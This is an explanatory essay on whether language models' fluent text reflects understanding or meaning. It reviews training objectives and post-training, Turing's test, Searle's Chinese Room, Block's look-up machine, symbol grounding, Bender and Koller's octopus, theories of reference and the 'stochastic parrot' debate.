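# Whether statistical fluency can stand in for understanding in AI systems

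## Next-word prediction, fluency and what understanding could mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what came before. Companies train such models on very large collections of writing and build them into products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, summarise contracts and explain test results in prose that could pass for the work of a competent person. Researchers disagree about whether such a system understands any of that prose. Some hold that a program built to predict words only matches patterns, while others hold that predicting words well enough takes some grasp of what the words are about. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the debate as starkly polarised, with no agreed way to settle it.

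The dispute matters outside philosophy because people treat fluency as a sign of understanding, as they do with each other, and decide on that basis how far to trust what they read. They can see that an answer is fluent, meaning grammatical, coherent and relevant to the question, but they can't see understanding. Judging whether fluency is a reliable sign takes some knowledge of how a model produces text and a clearer idea of what "understanding" would be.

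### What the training rewards

A model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one:

$$P(w_t \mid w_1, w_2, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The program writes by picking a token using these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Most major models still learn by predicting the next token, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a technical study of their internals.

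Training needs a score for how badly a prediction went. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out for a stretch of T tokens as

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

At each position, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 (using natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program then slightly changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the average loss. No person has to mark the answers, because whatever token comes next in the collected text counts as the right answer.

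Suppose that 60% of the texts containing "The capital of Australia is" go on with "Canberra", which is correct, while 30% go on with "Sydney" and 10% with "Melbourne". Here is the average loss for three possible predictors:

| Predictor | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the texts | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Slightly off the texts | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.92 |
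| Almost sure of the right answer | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.85 |

The predictor that is almost sure of the truth does worst, with about twice the loss of the one that copies the shares. This holds in general. As *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) lays out, the cross-entropy between the texts' distribution p and the model's distribution q splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

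H(p) measures how unpredictable the texts are, and no model can reduce it. The other term measures the mismatch between the model and the texts, and it is zero only when q equals p. Neither term measures whether the texts are true, so if 60% of them had named Sydney, the best predictor would have named Sydney 60% of the time.

That account is a little too simple for real models, which see more than five words. If the page already contains factual errors, "Sydney" becomes more likely, so a model can lower its loss by tracking how reliable the page is. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports some evidence for this from news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true or certainly false. Two false events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. The effect is small in absolute terms, and event labels are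 only a rough stand-in for the truth of statements, but it suggests that tracking something like truth can improve prediction.

For a more direct test, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, models with 86 million weights gave it 59%, and smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and they did favor the correct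 solutions over one false rule of a different design. Still, the results suggest that training may not favor the correct answer in the Australian example, because "Sydney" is a consistent error, repeated across many texts.

The probabilities alone don't determine what the program prints. If it always takes the most likely token, it prints "Canberra" every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, it prints "Sydney" in about three answers out of ten. Developers usually choose something in between by adjusting a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the 60/30/10 split becomes roughly 78/20/2. A single answer, right or wrong, is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned.

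### What later training changes

Hardly anyone uses a model straight from this stage. Millière and Buckner call it a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine", liable to continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers first train the model on example instructions paired with good responses, using the same loss as before. Then, in preference training, raters compare two candidate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Many developers also train the model on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

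Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the predictor itself rather than putting a polite filter in front of it, because it alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. In the Australian case, the people who write example answers will write "Canberra", and raters will mostly prefer it, so its share should rise well above 60%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training does reduce some errors that models pick up from their data, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

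Post-training can make a system right more often while making its probabilities a worse guide to when it is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models the same questions many times and grouped the answers by meaning. In models trained only to predict text, the most common answer's share of the samples closely matched its accuracy when the answers were short and direct. If that answer made up 70% of the samples, it was right about 70% of the time. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically disrupted this match.

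Because of post-training, "it only predicts the next word" is a poor description of a finished system. Millière and Buckner call inferring a system's abilities from its training task the "redescription fallacy". The inference ignores later training and mistakes the task that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, illustrate this by comparing Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy after children played with it and its makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never reworked it for that use. On this view, language models are like Play-Doh because developers rework them to answer questions and give advice.

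The argument does not establish understanding, because a word predictor that has become an advice-giver can still be ignorant. Grzankowski and colleagues set the question of meaning aside. Whether a model understands depends on how it does its task, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training objective reveals little about this. A network that correctly completes "37 + 48 =" might have stored that sum or acquired a way of adding, and its loss on sums in its training data would be the same either way.

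### Form, fluency and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, a much-discussed sceptical paper, Bender and Koller (2020) define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, pixels, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language. In the fullest sense, meaning links an expression to what the speaker intends to communicate, and understanding is recovering that intent from the expression. They distinguish this from conventional meaning, which stays constant wherever people use the expression. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the conventional meaning of the words doesn't specify a hand tucked into the coat, so the listener has to work out that the photographer wants that pose.

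Fluency is a property of form. Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is fluent and meaningful but false, while "Australia capital, is Canberra" is clumsy but true. A sentence can also be fluent, meaningful and true even if whoever or whatever produced it understood none of it, as when a tourist reads aloud from a phrasebook and the listener supplies the meaning. Bender and Koller go on to argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. That conclusion does not follow from the definitions alone.

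### A table, an equation and two scientists

"Understanding" could mean recovering a speaker's intent, but it could also mean other things, and many quarrels about AI come from mixing these meanings up. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers in cognitive science, philosophy and computer science, sorts them. It begins by asking for precision about which system is supposed to understand which target. A model on its own is a different system from the same model with web search and a skilled person writing its prompts, and English grammar is a different target from English law.

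Their main example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances. On a particular test it is right for 83% of the inputs. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newtonian physics,

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air resistance, and on the same test EQUATION is right for only 76% of the inputs. Two imaginary scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark holds that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, because test performance is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode gives the prize to EQUATION, because its inner workings capture how distance depends on time, and treats the scores as indirect evidence at best. They agree about both programs in every factual detail, so running the test again would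 not help them.

Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, on which understanding consists in having the right internal properties, such as representations, algorithms and perhaps a world model that mirrors the structure of what it describes. It is hard to say which properties count and to find them reliably. They must also shape the system's behavior. We would hesitate to credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying it, even if a brain scan showed the law encoded in their head.

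On an ability-based account, understanding is what a system can do. Dr Benchmark holds a view of this type, but others can hold one without accepting Dr Benchmark's verdict, since the relevant ability may be wider than the test. Suppose the table lists only whole seconds. LOOK-UP then has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres. If half the questions in a new test use unlisted times, and LOOK-UP keeps its 83% on the listed half and fails the rest, its score falls to about 42%. EQUATION stays near 76%, provided air resistance matters no more for the new times than for the old, so it now ranks above LOOK-UP although neither program has changed. On this account, it is still hard to know how wide an ability a set of results supports, such as whether it covers falling objects in general or only compact ones in thin air.

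Either account can also require a certain causal history or experience. When an image classifier outputs "class 949", a natural reason for saying the label is about strawberries is that people photographed strawberries and labelled the photographs. Causal history might even favour LOOK-UP if its entries came from measuring real objects falling through real air, though only for a narrow target. As for experience, when a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is, she means that the girl has not experienced it, even if she can define the word. Requiring experience does not distinguish the two programs, but it may partly explain the appeal of John Searle's Chinese Room, the thought experiment in which a man answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook.

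A language model is neither of these programs. It produces text found nowhere in its training data and has limited capacity to memorise, so Millière and Buckner deny that it is literally a look-up table. It does, however, store some passages word for word. Beckmann and Queloz, whose own account is model-based, expect to find both crude and sophisticated mechanisms in the same network. If they are right, the question of whether language models understand has no single answer, and the useful question is which kind of mechanism handles a given task.

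### Why fluency is a proxy

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it their target. Chen and colleagues apply it to tests of machine understanding. A school judged by its exam results will drill its pupils for the exam, and the results then become a poorer measure of what the pupils know. The same worry applies to fluent text.

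Fluency is an observable proxy for understanding. It works fairly well for people, because someone who writes clearly and at length about kidney failure has usually studied kidneys and could handle a follow-up question. A text predictor becomes fluent in a different way, since its training directly rewards resemblance to human writing. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that a model that minimises next-token loss produces output that tests on a run of several tokens cannot distinguish from the training text. If such a test could distinguish them, the model could use the difference to predict better. Training therefore produces fluency whether or not the model understands. Understanding may develop too, perhaps because it helps with prediction, but showing that it has requires evidence other than fluent text.

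The link would not matter for many uses. LOOK-UP's record on the times in its table is a good reason to consult it about those times. But nobody can test a language model in advance on every question people will bring to it, and its past successes are evidence about new questions only if whatever produced them also works on those questions. Understanding is supposed to do so. Beckmann and Queloz describe it as a grasp of how things connect, which lets one cope with new circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different.

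Chen and colleagues use the American bar exam as an example. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could score within the top 10%. A licensing board accepts such a score from a law graduate because people who score that well tend to have knowledge and experience that the exam doesn't test, so nobody has to check for these separately each time. Anyone evaluating a language model does have to check for them, and trust based on the score alone may be misplaced.

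## Philosophical arguments over whether a text predictor's words have meaning

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and much of the philosophical debate over language models began as objections to it. Some critics hold that no behaviour, however good, is enough for understanding. Others question whether the word "Canberra" refers to a city when a program trained only on text prints it. These objections are separate because a speaker can use words that refer to things without understanding them, as a tourist does when reading aloud from a phrasebook.

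### Turing's game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to argue about, so he replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man pretending to be a woman and a woman trying to help the interrogator, and has to say which is which. Then a computer takes the man's role and pretends to be human. Turing asked whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often as before.

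The argument depends on the premise that conversation of this quality is enough to credit a machine with thought. One objection was that a machine could write a sonnet without understanding a word of it. Turing replied that we have only behaviour to go on when judging each other, too, and pointed to the oral exam, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer says it wouldn't scan, so the examiner tries "a winter's day", and keeps asking until memorised answers would run out. Turing therefore had in mind a test too searching to pass with fluent small talk alone.

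Language models can now win a short version of the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people chat with a human and a model at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than the real humans it played against. They picked Meta's Llama-3.1-405B 56% of the time, about as often as the humans. Both models had instructions to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without those instructions, people picked them 36% and 38% of the time, respectively.

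That drop is evidence against reading the score as a measure of understanding, because a paragraph about slang doesn't change what a model knows. The older systems' scores add to that evidence. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o 21% of the time. Benjamin Bergen said in the same article that the models were winning by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

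Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, deny that any computer has passed Turing's own version of the test. Turing set no time limit, and the pass mark was the interrogators' error rate in the man-and-woman game, not 50%. The researchers ran 37 rounds each of that game and the computer version, with no time limit. Interrogators told the man from the woman in 16 rounds, which is no better than guessing, but identified the computer in 36. They took about 14 minutes on average with the computer and 24 with the man and woman.

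However, the computer was GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old, and its instructions told it to answer formally in no more than two sentences, a poor way to imitate a student. Jones and Bergen also ran a 15-minute version with GPT-5, and interrogators correctly identified the human in only 41% of the games. A current model given a good persona would probably do much better than GPT-4-Turbo did under Turing's rules, though nobody has reported trying it.

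Turing's premise does not depend on how a machine acquired its abilities, so it applies equally to a model trained on pictures or on human feedback. For the same reason, we cannot use it to distinguish a good imitation of understanding from real understanding, if there is a difference.

### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a machine could give the same answers as a person without understanding anything. He was arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could answer as a person would, because it had stored information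 about how restaurant visits usually go.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, in the ordinary way. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. Searle concludes that a computer running Schank's program doesn't understand the stories either, because it has nothing more than he has in the Chinese case.

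In later work, Searle reduced the Chinese room argument to three premises: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and formal operations on symbols are not enough to produce contents. Few people dispute the first two, so the argument depends mainly on the third, which the thought experiment is meant to make believable.

Critics at Berkeley answered that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, scratch paper and stores of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. If the critics say that he then contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only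 that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

This looks like a stalemate. Searle fairly objects that the only reason to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that it passes the Turing test, when the question was whether passing is enough. But his critics can reply that the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether a process inside him understands it, just as his ignorance of his own digestion doesn't show whether he digests food. Searle also merely asserts what they deny when he describes what the Chinese subsystem knows.

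Searle's Chinese room is also persuasive partly because it is small. A model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for every token it produces. A man doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need over 6,000 years per token. Scale isn't one of Searle's premises, so this doesn't refute his argument, but it makes a hunch about what the man would notice harder to trust.

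The reply that matters most for newer systems came from Yale. It holds that a computer placed in a robot, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs, would understand because its symbols would connect with the world. Searle notes that this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the legs, but he knows none of this and follows the same sort of rules as before. If Searle is right about text, a model doesn't gain understanding by training on images or operating machines, since a picture reaches the network as numbers, just as a sentence does. Human feedback doesn't help either, because it only changes the rules the model follows.

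Searle grants that machines can think, since brains are machines, but he says the brain's "causal powers" set it apart. He argues that a network of water pipes that copied every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would still lack these powers. But he says only that they produce understanding, so nobody can check whether a new machine has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies Searle's broader opponent as functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in neurons or in transistors. A functionalist will find understanding in water pipes no more absurd than understanding in neurons, and the intuition that pipes can't understand won't settle the dispute.

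Searle accepts behaviour as evidence of a mind, which makes his position less extreme than people often suppose. He says that if a robot behaved just like us, and we knew nothing more about it, we would find it rational and even irresistible to attribute a mind to it. In his view, we should withdraw that attribution once we learn that a formal program produced the behaviour.

### A machine that looks up every reply

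The American philosopher Ned Block made a more modest case against Turing in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagined that programmers had written out all of those in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would get through an hour of any questioning, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, because any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

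Block's premise is that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. This is weaker than Searle's and easier to accept, because it does not rule out that a program of the right kind could be intelligent.

Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of only 100 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

and even if just ten tokens made sense at each point there would be 10^100 sensible strings, against about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A language model has nowhere near enough weights to hold such a table, so it must be doing something more economical. Adding images to the conversation only makes the table larger.

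A long, open conversation is better evidence of understanding than Block's example might suggest. It can rule out the crudest alternative, that the system is looking up stored replies, though it can't prove that the system understands. Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who thinks that models interpolate, doing well on cases close to their training examples but unreliably beyond them. Some evidence supports this view, since superficially rewording a task can make a model's performance collapse. But a model, like a person, can fail at a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Block's argument leaves these questions to be settled by experiment, and they arise for every model, however it was trained.

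### Dictionaries and an octopus

Searle also held that a computer's symbols "don't symbolize anything" except in the minds of the people who program and use it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this into a problem for engineers. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each entry leads only to other Chinese entries and never to what any of them mean. Someone who already knows a language might succeed by relying on what they know of the world, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, but learning Chinese this way as a first language would be hopeless.

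Harnad's remedy was to tie some symbols to things the system can pick out with its senses. Other symbols can then get their meaning from these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

This argument assumes that symbols defined only through other symbols never acquire a meaning of their own. That applies directly to a model trained on text alone, but much less to one also trained on captioned photographs, which is close to what Harnad recommended. Not every word needs its own picture, because "zebra" can be grounded through "horse". A critic could still object that looking at other people's photographs is a poor substitute for moving among horses. Harnad, for one, wanted machines to pass a robotic version of Turing's test. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991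 to 2019, reserved a gold medal for passing a test of that kind, and Temtsin and colleagues record that nobody won it.

Bender and Koller made the case against text predictors in particular thirty years after Harnad, using a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will respond to almost anything A sends. O then cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

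O handles small talk well. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it turned out. O can't build one because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has seen B respond to similar news with something like "Cool idea, great job!" and sends that. The reply may satisfy A, but Bender and Koller say that would be because A supplies the meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O has never seen a similar message and can't work out a plan because it knows nothing about bears or sticks, so the bear eats A before A notices the deception.

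Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the message in which someone being chased by a bear asks for help, and its continuations were useless. Current chatbots give sensible advice. The octopus story was therefore a poor forecast of how models would behave, though that alone doesn't refute its argument about meaning. One reason the forecast failed is that the octopus, O, could learn only from two people's messages, whereas models train on a vast amount of writing, some of it about bears.

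But the argument doesn't depend on the forecast. Bender and Koller could say the same thing about good advice on bears as they say about the catapult reply, that the reader supplies the meaning. Their conclusion depends on their definition of meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and on their claim that a learner given only forms can't learn that relation because it gets no examples of it. The definition is reasonable, but the claim is more doubtful, since people write about the world and the patterns in their writing depend partly on how the world is. How much of the relation a learner could recover from those patterns is partly a mathematical question, and the proofs on it need separate discussion.

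Bender and Koller also allowed that a system might learn some meaning from form combined with something else, such as images, or texts that people have labelled to show which statements follow from others. Their argument as stated therefore doesn't cover most current systems. For example, the raters' judgements used in preference training contain some information about what people want when they make a request. The octopus had no such information, though how much meaning a model learns from it is an open question.

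### Names with a history

Another reply is that it doesn't matter that the model has never encountered anything its words are about. Most of us have never met the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and many people who know his name could tell you only that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind discovered first. If a name referred to whoever fitted the description in the speaker's head, those people would be talking about Dedekind when they say "Peano". The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that they are still talking about Peano, because they got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

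Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that the history of the text a model trains on may be enough for names in its output to refer to the people they name. People used "Peano" to talk about Peano, and a model trained on their writing prints "Peano" because they did. The philosopher Hilary Putnam described an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail doesn't depict Churchill because nothing connects the ant with him, whereas a model is connected to Peano through its training data.

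The argument is weakest on intention. Kripke required that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the people it came from, and a text predictor may have no intentions. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and likes it as a name for a pet aardvark repeats the name but does not refer to the emperor.

Jessica Pepp argues in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) that a name can refer even when its producer has no intention to refer. Steffen Koch also does without intentions in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), treating training itself as a mechanism that preserves reference, so that names in the output keep the reference they had in the training data. Koch's view has some plausibility. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor, because they don't intend to use the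 name as others did. The example suggests that the intention serves to prevent a change of use, and training also prevents this by penalising a model for using "Napoleon" differently from the training texts.

The history of a name's use does not always determine whom it refers to. Michael Jordan is the name of both a famous basketball player and a well-known computer scientist, and the training data contains uses of the name that trace back to each. A person who says "Michael Jordan" means whichever one they have in mind. When a model produces the name, a reader can usually tell from the surrounding text which one is meant. If the sentence is ambiguous, though, either nothing determines the reference or something inside the model does, in addition to the name's history.

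Baggio and Murphy (2026), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions but object to extending it. It fits proper names best. It's hard to see what a causal chain from "although", "unfair" or "seldom" would lead back to, and most words in a contract or a medical letter are more like these than like "Peano". Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who look for meaning in the speaker's mind and not in links between words and objects, so they think a causal history leaves out most of what needs explaining.

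Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words can refer to things because the text it is trained on comes with histories that connect words to those things. Their argument therefore doesn't require the model to learn from images or feedback. Even if they are entirely right, this would show little about understanding, since their own examples depend on people who refer to things they know almost nothing about.

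### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill reject the view that reference is central to meaning. They argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts in the same mind. For example, someone who knows how checkmate relates to the king, check, legal moves and the end of the game knows what checkmate is, and seeing a chessboard would add very little. On this view, a model whose internal states stood in the same relations would have at least part of the meaning.

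Piantadosi and Hill's argument assumes that conceptual role is enough, or nearly enough, for meaning. That role depends on how a model's internal states relate to each other, which nobody can work out from its training task or data. Piantadosi and Hill therefore say that researchers have to examine the states themselves, which turns a philosophical dispute into an empirical one.

The standard objection, also from Putnam, is that a word's role alone doesn't fix what it is about. He imagines a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another compound that looks, tastes and behaves like H₂O. Before chemistry, people on both planets would connect "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same way, yet their words would refer to different substances. Defining words by their roles therefore has the same problem as Harnad's dictionary, even though the words are better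 connected.

It also matters which relations between words count towards their meaning. "Salt" and "pepper" often appear together, but calling something salt implies nothing about pepper, whereas "checkmate" implies that the game is over. A model trained on word patterns could learn both kinds of link without distinguishing them. If every link counted towards meaning, no two people would mean the same thing by any word, since no two people have all the same associations.

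Putnam's objection would be weaker if conceptual role were only part of what determines meaning. Block defended such a theory for human thought, with connection to the world as the other factor. For a language model, the histories that Mandelkern and Linzen describe could supply that connection. Combining the two replies seems more promising than using either alone, though it would still require evidence that models have the right conceptual roles. Training on images or actions adds more relations, some of them to what a camera records, which makes conceptual role richer without changing the principle.

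### New names and learned functions

The view that a model's words inherit their meaning from human texts has difficulty with cases where there is no such meaning to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), first defend the view by comparing a model to a library. A library is full of meaningful sentences, but nobody thinks the library means anything by them. A model may likewise be a technology that passes on what people have written. New sentences are not a great problem for this view, because they can get their meaning from the human texts the model draws on.

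New names are a problem for the view that a model's words refer only through earlier human use. Suppose a model writes a program, names one part "ledger_sweeper", and keeps using that name. No person has used the name for that part, so no chain of use leads back to a person. If "ledger_sweeper" refers to something, the chain starts with the model's own use. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists could easily accept that explanation, because they hold that a system has such attitudes whenever assuming so explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this is a low standard, which very simple creatures would meet, and that meeting it does not show whether a system is conscious.

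One could defend the comparison of a language model to a library by saying that the user gives a name the model introduces its reference by going along with it. This works for a chat but less well for agents, which now spend hours on a software task, naming files and functions and later finding them by those names, with no person reading along. The argument against the comparison depends on the premise that such names refer, and training models to act has made that premise harder to deny.

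In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière separate several things that people call grounding and argue that the one at issue is reference, a connection between a system's internal states and what those states are about. They look to post-training for what text prediction is missing, and their answer relies on the idea that things can acquire functions through selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept our ancestors alive and so explains why we have hearts.

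Next-word training selects a model's internal states for predicting text, which in the Australian example meant reproducing people's mistakes along with their knowledge. If raters then reward "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, the states behind that answer persist because they produced a correct answer about Australia. On this theory, those states have acquired the function of tracking a fact, and their connection to the world no longer depends on a reader. Mollo and Millière also argue, against Harnad, that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this connection. A system could match pictures to captions without any of its states having the function of representing horses.

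The argument depends on what training selects for. Raters reward answers they believe or like, and where those differ from the true ones, the function a model acquires might be closer to pleasing raters than to tracking facts. The case for a fact-tracking function is stronger for tasks that a program checks, because code that fails its tests gets no reward even if people like how it looks.

### The stochastic parrot

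The best-known phrase in the debate, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about whether language models were getting too big. It discusses their environmental impact and the danger of training on undocumented internet text that overrepresents dominant viewpoints. The phrase, in which "stochastic" means governed by chance, appears in a short passage on why readers might take a model's output for more than it is. Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model stitches together linguistic forms according to probabilities, without reference to meaning.

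The passage denies that the text is based on any intention to communicate, model of the world, or model of the reader's state of mind, on the grounds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer broadly sympathetic to the paper, went through the passage sentence by sentence and raised the obvious objection that much of the internet is people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio's answer is that the data preserves the form of those exchanges but not the intent behind them. Salvaggio found the denial about the reader's mind the hardest to accept, because an industry now adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader.

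It is better to judge separately whether a language model has intentions, a model of the world, and a model of the person it is answering. The first depends on what one thinks intentions are, as it did for Lederman and Mahowald. The other two depend on what researchers find inside the language model, and no description of its training data could settle them in advance.

Critics have mostly attacked the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a whole. The psychologist Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls it an insult to people's intelligence and asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are "credulous dolts". This argument is weak, since many people mistook GPT-4.5 for a young introvert. Lupyan argues more convincingly that knowing a language means being able to use it. Some linguists fault models for failing to draw a sentence's structure as a particular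 theory requires, but Lupyan replies that a five-year-old can't do that either and still talks very well. "What counts is use!" Bender and colleagues could agree that models handle the forms of language superbly. They disagree with Lupyan about whether producing those forms counts as using language if nobody means anything by them.

Others think the label was once fair but no longer is. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) holds that the label described models trained only to predict the next word, and that today's products are nothing like those models.

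By 2026 people were using the phrase so loosely that Margaret Mitchell and Bender, who both co-wrote the paper, wrote about it again. Mitchell had signed the original as Shmargaret Shmitchell. In the title of her new post, which Salvaggio cites, she denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. This doesn't retract the paper, which applied the phrase to language models and the text they generate, not to AI in general. Bender wrote a post of "frequently unasked questions" about the phrase, and she also objects to the word "AI". Bender (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) argues in an encyclopedia-style article from January that the term picks out no coherent set of technologies, and that grouping together programs for folding proteins, playing chess and producing text creates the illusion of one thing that can learn anything. On that view, "AI is just a stochastic parrot" is already mistaken in treating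 AI as one thing. The phrase doesn't fit a chess program, for example, because a chess program produces no language for people to misread.

Bender has not softened the claim that language models don't understand. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, a public radio report, Bender describes the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a way to "make vivid" that idea. The reason given in 2021 was that the text has no communicative intent behind it because the training data left out the listener. That reason needs updating, because developers now train models on replies that people wrote for a reader and on judgements of how well a reply served the person who asked. The text may still lack communicative intent, but that would need a different explanation.

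## Proofs about how much meaning text alone can carry

Bender and Koller used thought experiments, such as the one about the octopus, to argue that form alone can't teach meaning. Other researchers have since looked for proofs. A proof needs an exact definition of meaning, and researchers have chosen different ones: which expressions have the same value, which sentences follow from which, or what a speaker had in mind on a particular occasion. Most of the proofs also assume an ideal learner with unlimited text. If that learner can't recover meaning, a real model probably can't either, but a real model may not be able to do everything the ideal learner can.

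### Learning from a programmer's tests

Bender and Koller also imagined a system that reads all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run, and argued that it could never learn what the programs do. One reply is that programmers leave clues in their tests, in lines such as `assert x == 3`, which halts the program with an error unless x equals 3. Since people mostly write assertions they expect to hold, a system that saw enough of them might work out what `x = 3` does.

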